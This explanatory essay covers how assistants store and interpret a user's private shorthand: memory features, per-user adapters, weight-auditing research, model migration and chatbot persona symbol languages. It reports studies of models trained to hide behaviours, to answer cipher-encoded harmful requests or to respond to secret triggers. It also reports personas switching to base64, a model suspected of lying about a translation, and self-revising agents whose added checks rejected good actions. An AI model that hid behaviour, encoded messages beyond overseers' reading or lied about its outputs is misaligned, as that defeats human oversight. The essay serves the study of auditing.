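In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a control called "memory sources", which lists items such as past chats, saved memories or files that contributed to a personalized reply. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* describes it as showing some of the context behind an answer, and OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. The list isn't included when a user shares a conversation. If Dana sent her business partner a link to the May chat, the partner would see her six words and the assistant's reply, but not the sources that contributed to the reply.

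Dana could check roughly by opening an ordinary new chat and asking what "gentle" means for payment reminders, then asking again in a temporary chat with personalization turned off. If only the first answer mentioned the late fee, ChatGPT must have got that from something it had stored or could access. The comparison wouldn't show which source it used, and ChatGPT might still act on a different meaning from the one it gave.

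ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes references to a topic less frequent but doesn't remove the source either. A user who chose it for an outdated meaning of "gentle" might not see that meaning again, even though the model could still use the old chats that contain it.

### Claude's topics and searchable chats

Anthropic has recently moved in the opposite direction, from one summary to separate entries. According to Syracuse University, it gave all users of its assistant Claude automatic memory in March 2026, in the form of a running summary built from their chats. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announces a newer design in which Claude writes short files on individual topics during a conversation. Users can open, edit or delete each file. The help page still describes the older summary, updated every 24 hours, for some Enterprise customers.

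A file about invoices would be a natural place for the definition of "gentle", and Dana could find it more easily there than in a long profile. But Claude decides what to write unless she tells it what to save. By default it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, so if Dana called a medical appointment "the Thursday thing", Claude normally wouldn't save an explanation of the phrase.

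According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the owners of a company account can't open a member's memories in the product, but exports of the company's data include them. The system doesn't log a member's edits to those memories. An overseer who exported Dana's file in August could read the definition as it stood then, but would have no log showing whether she had changed it since May.

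Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memory entries that came from it. In the older design, Claude's summary dropped information from deleted conversations. The newer design can therefore leave an overseer with a definition but not the conversation it came from, while the older one could remove both.

Claude can also search old chats using *retrieval-augmented generation*. When a user refers to something from the past, a search program looks for matching passages and adds them to the model's input. Claude shows each search as a step in the conversation and links to the chats it used. These links are the best evidence any of these products offers, because they lead to the original words rather than a later description of them.

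The search can still miss the passage that explains the shorthand. Dana and the assistant worked out the milder reminders before she named them, so the March exchange may not contain the word "gentle". A search for that word could instead return ten later chats in which she used it without explaining it. The models that Tan and colleagues tested had the same trouble when the turns about a figure were missing.

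Claude's searches also don't cross the boundaries of projects, which are separate workspaces within an account. If Dana had agreed on the milder reminders inside a project for one client, a search from an ordinary chat wouldn't find that conversation. Claude might then give the word its usual meaning.

### Shorthand in an adapter's weights

The memory systems that OpenAI and Anthropic describe all keep text. Researchers have also built systems that give each user an adapter. *Small Is Enough* (2026), for example, presents a tool that learns to rewrite machine-edited text in one person's style. *Small Is Enough* (2026) uses a common method called LoRA, which leaves each of the model's large weight matrices W unchanged and adds a small correction:

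W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here A and B are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α sets the strength of the correction. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 8 adds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Training adjusts these added numbers to make the user's wording more probable.

The correction affects every calculation the adapted layers perform, so the context window doesn't need to include a sentence about the user. Dana could delete the whole adapter but couldn't remove just one exception from it. An overseer with full access to the file wouldn't learn much from it.

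*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) reduces what the system stores for each user to eight numbers, which adjust components that all users share. The paper suggests that this separation offers a basis for targeted auditing. The separation would make it easier to see which part of the system belongs to Dana, but reading a definition of Dana's shorthand from eight numbers would be no easier than reading it from 65,536.

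### Comparing the model before and after

An auditor who doesn't have the training data can compare the adapted model with the original. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on the same unrelated web text. They record the activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, and subtract one set from the other:

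δ = h(adapted) − h(original)

They average this difference over the first few words of 10,000 texts. They then translate the average into likely words, and add an amplified version of it back to the model to exaggerate what the training taught. One of their test models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The words recovered from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

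The researchers gave this kind of information about 33 specially trained models to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each had learned. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models. It recovered finer details much less often, scoring at least 4 on a five-point scale for 30% of the models.

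These models had trained on very uniform material. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, none of the agents scored above 2 on average. General training for conversation left little or no detectable trace. An adapter trained on a year of Dana's chats would fall between these extremes, since invoices would be only one subject among many. Even a good result might be just "polite payment reminders", which an overseer could have guessed from the emails.

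### Asking the model what it learned

An auditor could also ask the adapted model to describe what its adapter changed. Most models do this poorly without further training, so Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a second adapter that makes a model describe the changes made by the first.

Researchers created 4,760 small adapters, each of which made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when a message began with a secret code. They trained another adapter on 4,660 of these and tested whether it could name the topics of the other 100. Its answers scored about 4.8 out of 5, while the models' own answers about what they had trained on scored about 1.2.

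The researchers then trained it to report the codes instead, and it got none of the 100 right. This result is more relevant to private shorthand, because the code is like Dana's word and the topic is like what the assistant does in response. The method might reveal that an adapter had taught the assistant to leave out late fees, but not that the word "gentle" triggered the omission. Goel and colleagues suggest that codes may be inherently harder to recover, because a model can recognize an input without being able to produce it.

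Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a similar adapter on a much wider range of behaviours. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to have a worrying habit and not to admit it. An investigating agent that used the adapter found the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter described the habit correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

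It also detected, at least once for seven of nine models, that the model had learned to answer harmful requests written in cipher. But its reports said only that the models had become willing to help, without mentioning the ciphers. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages, while training had taught the models to produce the replies. Dana's shorthand would have the same problem if "gentle" appeared mostly in her messages and a developer trained an adapter to reproduce the assistant's replies.

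A personal adapter might also contain dozens of conventions. In another test, a model had learned 52 related habits, and the adapter trained to describe such habits uncovered 16 of them. It also produces many false reports, often attributing a habit from its own training examples to a model that doesn't have it. An overseer would have to check each description against what the assistant did.

The models in both studies came from researchers who had chosen what to hide. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, came closer to ordinary use by downloading 213 adapters published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They trained models to report whether an adapter had made them safer or riskier. For new adapters and new kinds of risk, their best method was right 56.3% of the time with one base model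 and 51.9% with another. Always giving the most common answer from training would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%.

None of these three studies looked for a real user's private vocabulary or tested an adapter that an assistant had built from one person's conversations. Their results suggest that an overseer could sometimes discover the general effect of such an adapter but would have little chance of recovering a glossary from it.

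### Giving the new word its own weights

A developer could make each new word's meaning easier to recover by keeping it in a known place. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add an invented word to the vocabulary of a small version of Gemma 3. They train only the word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it as input, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

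For each of seven concepts, such as flattery or very short answers, the researchers prepared 2,100 training examples. Each example ended with a request like "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, followed by a reply that fitted the concept. They measured the result on 100 other questions as the share of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples that the word had closed:

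(result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour)

The model's usual answers, for instance, averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% means the new word shortened answers to about two sentences.

The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, using a twelve-question questionnaire, and a larger model condensed the answers into one description. To test the description, they put it into the request in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*.

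| Concept | New word | Model's description | First synonym it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions usually worked well, but a description can work even if a person can't learn the word's meaning from it. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to give brief, confused or unhelpful replies, perhaps a single random word. When the model followed it, its answers were wrong even more often than the training examples, but a reader would have thought the word meant "unhelpful" rather than "incorrect". The model's synonyms for the same word included "small" and "tiny".

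Hewitt and colleagues call an expression a *machine-only synonym* for a new word if it affects the model the same way but people see no connection between the two. In an early test, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Two different models can therefore agree on a meaning that a human overseer would not guess.

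The researchers chose these concepts themselves, and each had far more training examples than Dana would supply for "gentle". The model could read the new words but not write them, whereas both partners normally write in their shorthand. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) removes that limit by also training the numbers a model needs to produce a new word.

Plug-in evaluation may be more immediately useful than the new words, because an overseer could apply it to a definition from any of these stores. As in the test for causal influence, the overseer would rerun the May request on a copy of Dana's assistant, this time replacing "gentle" with "in a polite tone". If the assistant wrote to six clients instead of four, the definition must have left something out. If it wrote to the same four, the overseer would still have to try other client lists, because an incomplete definition can produce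 the same result as "gentle" on one list.

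## What happens to learned shorthand when the model changes

To rerun Dana's request from May, an overseer needs a copy of her assistant that behaves as it did then. By August the assistant may have changed. It may have overwritten what it had learned about "gentle" as it learned from other work. Its developer may have replaced the base model and left Dana's notes as they were, or redesigned the memory so that the model receives different text about her.

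### Learning that overwrites earlier learning

A neural network uses the same weights for many abilities, so training it on new material can damage abilities it already has. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. This can happen to an adapter if a developer keeps training it on recent conversations.

*Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that changes its weights while it plays a reference game. The agent began as a network that captions photographs. In each turn, a person described one of four similar photographs and the network picked one. After receiving the correct answer, it adjusted its weights in six small steps to make the person's wording more probable for that photograph. Over six rounds with 57 people, its accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, compared with 25% for guessing. A copy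 that never adapted stayed only slightly above chance on the same descriptions.

A few sentences from one person could distort how the network understands everyone else. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty to its training:

Σᵢ D[ P_Θ(wᵢ | o, w\*) ‖ P_θ(wᵢ | o, w\*) ]

Here P_Θ is the original network's probability for each possible word at position i in a caption for photograph o, and P_θ is the adapted network's. The symbol w\* stands for the other words of the caption that the original network would have written. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

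D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) · log [ P(w) / Q(w) ]

Suppose the original network would continue a caption with "dog" 80% of the time and "puppy" 20% of the time. If the adapted network gives each word 50%, the penalty for that position is 0.19. If it gives "dog" 10% and "puppy" 90%, the penalty is 1.36. At every step, the researchers averaged the penalty over 50 photographs drawn at random from a large collection. The network could therefore still learn a partner's words for the four photographs in the game fairly freely, but changes to its descriptions of other things increased the penalty more.

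To test the penalty, the researchers adapted the network to one person's game and then gave it other people's descriptions of other photographs. Without the penalty, the adapted network was 10% less accurate than a network that had never adapted, and with the penalty it was 2% less accurate.

The penalty helps the assistant's other users, who need the assistant to keep understanding ordinary English, but it doesn't protect Dana's shorthand. It measures distance from the original network, which didn't have her meaning of "gentle", so an adapter that lost the meaning agreed in March might even incur a smaller penalty. Hawkins and colleagues used a separate technique, *rehearsal*, to preserve what the network had learned from its partner. At each step, they also trained it on earlier turns of the same game. Without this extra training, it identified the partner's photographs less reliably. To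 do the same for Dana, a developer would have to keep her old conversations.

### Eight partners in a row

*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent remembers earlier partners while it learns to work with new ones. It used Overcooked, a game in which players cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen. The players exchange no messages, so their conventions cover tasks such as who fetches the onions and who brings the plates.

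One agent trained with eight partners in turn, for 100 million steps each. The first three came from a method that produces partners that cooperate well with their own kind and badly with others. The other five were, in order, a program that imitates a person's simple rules, one that handles only onions, one that handles only plates, one that acts at random and one that does nothing. The partners never adapted, so the agent had to do all the adjusting.

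The researchers show the whole course of training for one kitchen. There, an agent with no protection against forgetting learned to work with each partner but lost most of that ability almost as soon as the next one arrived. Two methods that discourage changes to important weights preserved much more of it. Long after these agents had moved on to other partners, their scores with their earliest partners were still close to or above the best a single cook could achieve alone.

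One of these methods, called Online EWC, adds the following penalty:

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ\* is its value after earlier training, Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier tasks depended on the weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty discourages changes to the network's weights rather than to its outputs, as the KL penalty does.

Tomilin and colleagues also gave some agents a separate output layer for each partner. This helped the agents with protected weights, especially in harder kitchens, but did not help the unprotected agent. Its separate layers sat on top of layers that all partners shared, and further training kept changing the shared layers. Similarly, a private adapter for Dana may not preserve her shorthand if the model underneath it changes.

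Too much protection makes it hard for a model to learn new tasks. In a test with a sequence of different kitchens instead of different partners, the researchers compared Online EWC, which gradually counts old tasks less, with an older version that never does. On a scale where 1 is the best a single cook could do, Online EWC scored 1.55 after ten kitchens and the older version scored 1.60. After a hundred kitchens, Online EWC scored 1.45 and the older version scored 0.23, because its accumulated penalties had left it little room to learn.

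Agents can change how they work together while their score stays steady. The researchers measured how differently two agents in a team behaved, from 0 if they acted alike to 1 if their actions never overlapped. In the easiest kitchens, Online EWC had a forgetting score of only 0.06 for soup but 0.28 for this division of labour. The measure would not detect two agents swapping roles completely, because they would still differ by the same amount. Dana's clients might also keep paying on time after the assistant had stopped skipping those who needed longer, and she would have no reason to look into it.

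Agents that store what they learn as text can also lose it. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that kept a limited collection of written procedures for mathematics and discarded the least-used ones when the collection was full. As the agent moved from geometry to number theory, new procedures pushed out useful old ones. But the effect on accuracy was small. A version that merged similar procedures and protected proven ones finished at 59.3% on geometry, compared with 58.9% without these measures.

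Yu and colleagues found a larger difference when agents rewrote their own instructions to handle difficult customer-service tasks. Afterwards, these agents solved 41.8% of simple tasks, while agents that had to preserve the main aims and limits of their original instructions solved 52.8%. The unrestricted agents had added so many checks that they sometimes rejected good actions. An assistant that kept revising its rule for chasing invoices could lose Dana's exception in the same way, even if each revision seemed sensible at the time. If it discarded whatever it used least, a phrase she needs once a year for her accounts would be among the first things it dropped.

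### A new model with the old instructions

When a company replaces the base model, the assistant can act differently on Dana's notes even if the notes stay the same. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Prompt Migration*. Their company, Tursio, makes a product that turns everyday questions into database queries. They had refined the product's instructions until GPT-4-32k, an OpenAI model, passed every test. With the same instructions, the newer GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%.

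Some of the failures look much like misread shorthand. Both newer models treated a database column called TIMES_LATE as a reference to time, which it was not. GPT-4.1 also failed to sort results by date when a question contained a phrase such as "over time", because nobody had told it to. OpenAI warns in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows explicit instructions more closely than its predecessors but is less likely to infer unstated rules. Shorthand consists largely of such rules, so a model that follows instructions better can still understand Dana less well than its predecessor did.

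Tripathi and colleagues solved the problem by replacing a prompt of three short commands and some examples with a longer list of rules, including one to infer columns that the question didn't name. GPT-4.1 then passed every test. The new prompt is also easier for an outsider to read, because it spells out more of what the old one left to the model. But the developers knew what to rewrite only because their tests had known answers, and Dana has no such tests for "gentle".

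### Notes that one model writes and another reads

The most detailed study of inherited memory is Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*. They wrote 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions, and used random codes as the answers so that no model could know or guess them. They stored every history in four ways:

- as a complete transcript
- as short passages that a search program looks through for each question
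- as free-form notes written by a model
- as entries in a fixed schema, such as "project A – deadline – Friday", with a model filling in the values

Two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each wrote notes and schema entries, and each then answered questions from its own memory and from the other's. To express how much a model keeps when it inherits another's memory, Goyal and Ray use a ratio:

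(accuracy with inherited memory − chance) / (accuracy with own memory − chance)

Qwen answered 47.2% of questions correctly from its own notes and 33.9% from Llama's, so it kept 72% of its accuracy when it read Llama's notes. Accuracy by chance is practically zero because the codes are random.

| Memory | Reader | Own memory | Inherited memory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | 0.72 |
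| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | 1.26 |
| Fixed schema | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | 1.00 |
| Fixed schema | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | 1.00 |

Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, apparently because Qwen's notes were better. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, while Llama's had kept only 64.5% despite being slightly longer. The researchers report the two directions separately because averaging them would suggest that free-form notes transfer almost perfectly.

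The ratio compares the new model with how well it could have done using its own notes, whereas a user would compare it with the old model. Someone who switched from Llama to Qwen and kept the notes would see accuracy fall from 37.6% to 33.9%, a much smaller drop than the ratio suggests. Someone who switched the other way would see it go from 47.2% to 47.5%. In this study, most of the harm to accuracy occurred before the switch, when the first model wrote the notes.

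Goyal and Ray confirmed this by giving the models first the right note for each question and then the original event. With free-form notes, about 80% of the lost accuracy came from writing the notes, and only 6% from failing to find the right one. Having the new model rewrite the old notes in its own style didn't help. If this holds for shorthand, a new model's trouble with "gentle" is more likely to come from a missing definition than from the old model's wording.

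The fixed schema lost almost nothing, but the researchers had designed it around the kinds of events in their histories. An assistant's schema might have fields for clients, invoices and deadlines but none for a phrase that only one user understands. Even if it had one, a model would still have to fill it in and could wrongly define "gentle" as "polite tone", which the schema would then pass on unchanged.

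One of the five question types concerns aliases, which are the closest to private shorthand. The study gives no separate results for them, so we can't tell whether aliases survive a change of model better or worse than dates and deadlines do. Random codes are also easier in one respect because, unlike "gentle", they have no ordinary meaning that a model could use by mistake.

### A half-converted search index

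Assistants that search old chats often depend on a second model, which can also change. An *embedding model* turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, and the search program looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Numbers from two embedding models can't be properly compared, so a developer who changes the embedding model has to convert every passage again.

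Goyal and Ray tested an index with only half of its passages converted to the newer embedding model. Answers were right 42.6% of the time with the old model, 47.5% with the mixed index, and 54.5% with all passages converted, so converting half gained less than half of the available improvement. Both models produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the mixed index caused no error message. The rise in accuracy would also make it difficult for a developer to notice that some passages, possibly including the March exchange, had become harder to find.

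### Repairing an inherited memory

If old notes don't work well with a new model, a developer can have the model rewrite them or write new ones from the original transcripts. Goyal and Ray counted a repair as successful if it restored at least 90% of the accuracy that the new model achieved with its own fresh notes.

Rewriting the notes without the transcripts failed for all 48 histories in both directions. With the transcripts, Qwen succeeded for 34 histories, at a median cost of about 76 cents each. Llama succeeded for none because it always reached its output limit before finishing, though a higher limit might have changed that. Repairing the search index by converting all the passages worked in every case and cost about 1.3 cents per history.

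Some repairs made things worse. When Llama rewrote Qwen's notes in its own style, it dropped exact identifiers in 46% of the rewrites, and accuracy fell by about four percentage points. Llama had already been doing better with Qwen's notes than with its own, so these notes hadn't needed rewriting. Losing exact words is particularly harmful to shorthand, because a definition is of little use if the note no longer includes the phrase it defines.

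The March exchange could be more useful to Dana than any summary of it, because a later model could reread it and recover the exception for clients who need more time. But keeping the exchange for years reduces privacy, which is one reason a developer might delete it.

### Moving a personal adapter to a new model

An adapter adjusts one particular set of weights, so it may not fit the next model. For example, Alibaba changed the number and type of layers after Qwen3, so some parts of an adapter made for Qwen3 had nothing to attach to in Qwen3.5.

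*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for models that run on a phone. Its main test used 19 people who had each labelled between 92 and 251 films with tags such as "dark comedy". An adapter learned each person's habits, then chose one of 15 tags for films it hadn't seen. The researchers assumed the phone's maker would supply every new model with a general adapter for the task, trained on other people's tags.

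They also counted *negative flips*, answers that were right before the update and wrong after it. The table gives accuracy, with the share of previously correct answers that flipped in brackets:

| | Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3 4B to Qwen3.5 4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal adapter | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| Maker's general adapter | 38.9% (47%) | 46.7% (38%) | 43.3% (38%) |
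| New adapter trained on the person's tags | 56.7% (21%) | 61.2% (15%) | 57.2% (17%) |
| New adapter trained on the old model's answers | 56.2% (14%) | 59.5% (15%) | 56.7% (13%) |

Falling back on the general adapter lowered average accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points. Retraining on the person's own tags restored the average, but only because other answers became right while 15% to 21% of the previously correct ones became wrong. This matters for shorthand because a user relies on particular phrases. A better average wouldn't help Dana much if the model began to misread "gentle".

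Sometimes the new model has the same structure as the old one and the adapter still loads. When Chen and colleagues tried this with an updated version of Qwen3 4B, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Per 100 films, that is about 13 or 14 new mistakes, partly offset by about 6 new correct answers. The adapter file was unchanged, so an overseer who only compared the files would have found nothing wrong.

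Heirloom, the method in the last row of the table, trains a new adapter instead of copying the old one. The old personal model first reads up to 128 of the user's stored film descriptions, without their tags, and gives a probability for each of the 15 tags. The phone then unloads that model and trains the new adapter to match those probabilities. Training again uses the KL divergence to measure the mismatch, but here it pulls the new model towards the old one instead of holding a model near its starting point. The method depends on the personal model's answers. When the researchers instead used the old model with the maker's general adapter as the teacher, the new model's accuracy ended 11 to 15 points below the old personal model's.

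The method also worked fairly well when the phone had kept none of the user's film descriptions and 512 public ones were used instead, with accuracy finishing between 0.5 and 1.9 points below its old level. The old model's response to any film description can show something about a person's taste. But the old assistant's responses would show how it interpreted "the Tuesday thing" only if a training message contained that phrase, and no public collection would. A developer would therefore probably need Dana's own messages to transfer her conventions this way.

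Because the new adapter learns from the old model's answers, it also learns the old model's mistakes. If Dana's old assistant had misunderstood "gentle", its successor could learn the same misunderstanding. Chen and colleagues found that retraining on the user's own tags corrected more of these mistakes. Heirloom also deletes the old model's recorded answers after the transfer, which protects privacy but removes a record that an overseer could have used to compare the two models.

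Choosing among 15 tags is much simpler than carrying out a procedure with exceptions. In another test, the models wrote headlines in a user's style. Heirloom largely preserved their earlier similarity to the user's own headlines, but retraining on those headlines did better.

### When the memory system itself changes

OpenAI's June 2026 redesign changed what ChatGPT stores about its users and how. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026), one reason was that separate saved entries could contradict each other, such as one about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle. Combining those entries sensibly is useful, but Dana's two kinds of reminder could also look like a contradiction. A program that tried to reconcile them might keep only the newer rule and apply it every Tuesday.

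Some users say they lost instructions of this kind. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user Deltarune complained that an automatic summary can't preserve exact details and exceptions. Another user had saved detailed writing frameworks and workflows and used to call them up with a simple prompt. After the change, ChatGPT seemed to remember only the general idea, and some rules were partly or completely missing. A third feared that a detailed account of a business would be reduced to "the user works in jewelry".

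The second of these reports describes almost exactly what would happen to "the Tuesday thing" if its definition disappeared. Still, people mostly post on a support forum when they have a complaint, and nobody in the thread posted answers to the same prompt from before and after the change. The saved rules might have been lost, the system might have failed to supply them, or a different model might have interpreted them differently. An OpenAI employee replied that the summary wasn't meant to replace saved memories and passed the reports on to the company's developers.

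A user who can still switch back to the old saved memories could try the same phrase with the old and new memories, using the same model each time. If the phrase worked only with the old memories, the new ones would be the likely cause of the failure.

### Users who lost GPT-4o

The retirement of GPT-4o, which many people had used in ChatGPT for over a year, produced far more testimony. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, restored it after protests and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o. In them, many users doubted that the newer models could replace what they had built up through long use.

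*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that users described learning the model's quirks, developing ways to prompt it and building work routines around its answers, and that they felt its removal made this effort worthless. A convention depends on the habits of both the user and the model, so a user can lose something even if every stored note survives. Dana has learned which short phrases her assistant can handle, and if the model changed, she would have to find out again what she can leave unsaid.

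These posts also come from a self-selected group, since anyone who switched without difficulty had little reason to use the hashtag. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, perhaps 100,000 people. Researchers disagree about what the complaints mean. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets them more as grief over a lost attachment than as a judgement about ability, and states that no known published study had measured the users' claims. Some users may have been grieving while others had lost a useful tool, but we can't tell from the posts alone how many had lost working shorthand.

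OpenAI responded partly by letting users adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models. That might restore a familiar tone, but it wouldn't make a model any more likely to identify the clients Dana wanted to skip.

Wu also reports that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model the user had chosen. One model might therefore help establish a phrase and another interpret it a few messages later. Wu adds that after OpenAI withdrew the later version of GPT-4o from its service for developers, the newest dated copy it still offered was from November 2024, so an outside overseer could not rerun a conversation from late 2025 on an exact copy of the model.

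### What a direct test would need

These migration studies test whether facts, preferences and habits survive, but not conventions as such. Goyal and Ray use scripted histories, and Chen and colleagues use tags, ratings and headlines. OpenAI's tests of its new memory likewise covered facts, preferences and accuracy over time. None of this work tests how a later model interprets a phrase that a person and an agent developed together.

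A direct test would have to start with people and an assistant working together for several weeks, free to invent shorthand or not. Whenever a phrase became established, the person would write down what it meant, including any exceptions. These definitions must be hidden from the assistant, which could otherwise save them and make the task too easy. The phrases should also vary in how obvious their meanings are.

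The researchers would then change one thing at a time. Some assistants would get a new model with the old memory, others a new memory with the old model, and a few would keep both. The unchanged assistants are needed because the same system can give different answers on different days. Even when Chen and colleagues repeated the same training, the two adapters differed in accuracy by between two and three percentage points on average.

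The score should depend on what the assistant does, since it could recite the right definition and still write to the wrong clients. As in plug-in evaluation, each phrase would need to be tested in several situations, so that a nearly correct interpretation doesn't pass by luck. Cases where the assistant asks the user before acting should be counted separately from successes and mistakes. Dana would be much less bothered by a question about what "gentle" means than by an unwanted letter to a client.

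The test would also have to allow for phrases that a new model can guess. Suppose the new model acts correctly on 90% of requests with fresh notes written from the full history, 75% with inherited notes and 60% with no notes. Using the no-notes score as "chance" in the ratio from Goyal and Ray gives (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), so the inherited notes preserved half of what the shared history could have added. Dividing 75 by 90 gives 83%, which overstates what the notes preserved because it includes the 60 points that came from ordinary language.

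## Private vocabularies observed between users and chatbots

Nobody has run such a test, but since 2025 some people have posted long exchanges with their chatbots that are full of unusual symbols and terms. Researchers have also studied private chat logs that users agreed to share. Both show what people and chatbots write outside the laboratory, though neither is a typical sample.

### A survey of public posts

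In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, to learn what chatbots were doing with users who seemed to have developed psychosis. She was searching for unusual cases and found few full transcripts, so her survey can describe a pattern but not how common it is.

In a typical case, a user reports that ChatGPT has "awakened" as a *persona*, a character with its own name and style. The user and the persona then post together, often ending their posts with a row of symbols. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise that April. Most cases began with GPT-4o, and the posts became less frequent after OpenAI withdrew that model in August.

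The same themes and symbols recurred, especially spirals, "recursion" and the triangular signs of alchemy. The alchemical sign for fire often stands for a persona's self-awareness, also called "the Flame", and the user may have the title "Flamebearer". Some messages consist entirely of emoji and other symbols.

Users also write "spores", which are collections of information about one persona, meant to let it reappear in a new chat or in another company's model. A spore works much like a memory store, except that the user keeps it. A "seed" is a prompt meant to produce this general kind of persona in anyone's chatbot. An outsider can read a spore written in plain words more easily than the symbols, because it has to work as instructions for a model with no shared history. But people also try to disguise seeds and spores.

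In one exchange between two personas, the whole conversation switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what the messages said. The messages looked private, but she could decode them because base64 is a public code that needs no secret key. Dana's "gentle", by contrast, looks like an ordinary word but has a private meaning.

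### One message, several translations

To find out how much the symbols convey, Lopez asked several models to translate one message written almost entirely in them. She told the models only that the message was intended for an AI. She had to repeat some requests because she had left out a few characters, and sometimes she asked again for a more direct translation.

ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 gave related answers about breaking free of constraints. But ChatGPT 5 wrote that mind and heart are not meant to be chained, while Gemini wrote that they must not become chains that hold back the soul. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, described practical notes on protecting human imagination while machines help people think. Claude Sonnet 4 said on several attempts that it couldn't find a meaning, and Lopez thinks at least one of these denials was a lie.

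One line of the message shows how much the readings agree. It has chains, a cross and an SOS sign, followed by an arrow, then thread, a needle and a face with a dotted outline.

| Model | Its reading of the line |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | Breaking the chains of distress makes quiet repair possible |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | People can mend what is broken when nothing restricts them from asking for help |
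| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Escape from restrictive systems |
| Kimi K2 | When big systems break their safety nets, small-scale work mends people who would otherwise vanish |

Three of the four models mention mending, as almost anyone would on seeing a needle and thread. But they disagree about what the chains represent. ChatGPT 5 interprets breaking them as a release, while Kimi K2 interprets them as a safety net, so breaking them is a harm.

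Lopez concludes that the message communicates something but that "the fidelity is rather poor". She thinks the emoji stand for the ideas they most resemble, with mathematical signs as a rough grammar. She may still be overstating how much the message communicates, because nobody had recorded its intended meaning. Models trained on similar text could agree about needles and thread even if the original had no definite meaning. Shuffling the symbols and asking for new translations would help to check this. If the new translations agreed just as well, the order of the symbols had conveyed very little.

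Asking a model what a symbol means may also fail to reveal how the symbol affects it. *A Heart Means Recursion* (Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a programming problem that they could solve equally well with a loop or with recursion, where a function calls itself. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always used a loop when there was no picture, but always used recursion when the researchers added a picture of a red heart.

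The researchers also asked the models whether each of 288 coloured shapes meant recursion or iteration. The models' answers correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.31) with the shapes' effects, which differed greatly from one model to another. The shapes were shown as pictures, and written descriptions of them had much less effect, so emoji in a text message might not influence a model in this way. Still, an overseer would learn more by removing a symbol and rerunning the request than by asking the model what the symbol means.

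### The same symbols from many chatbots

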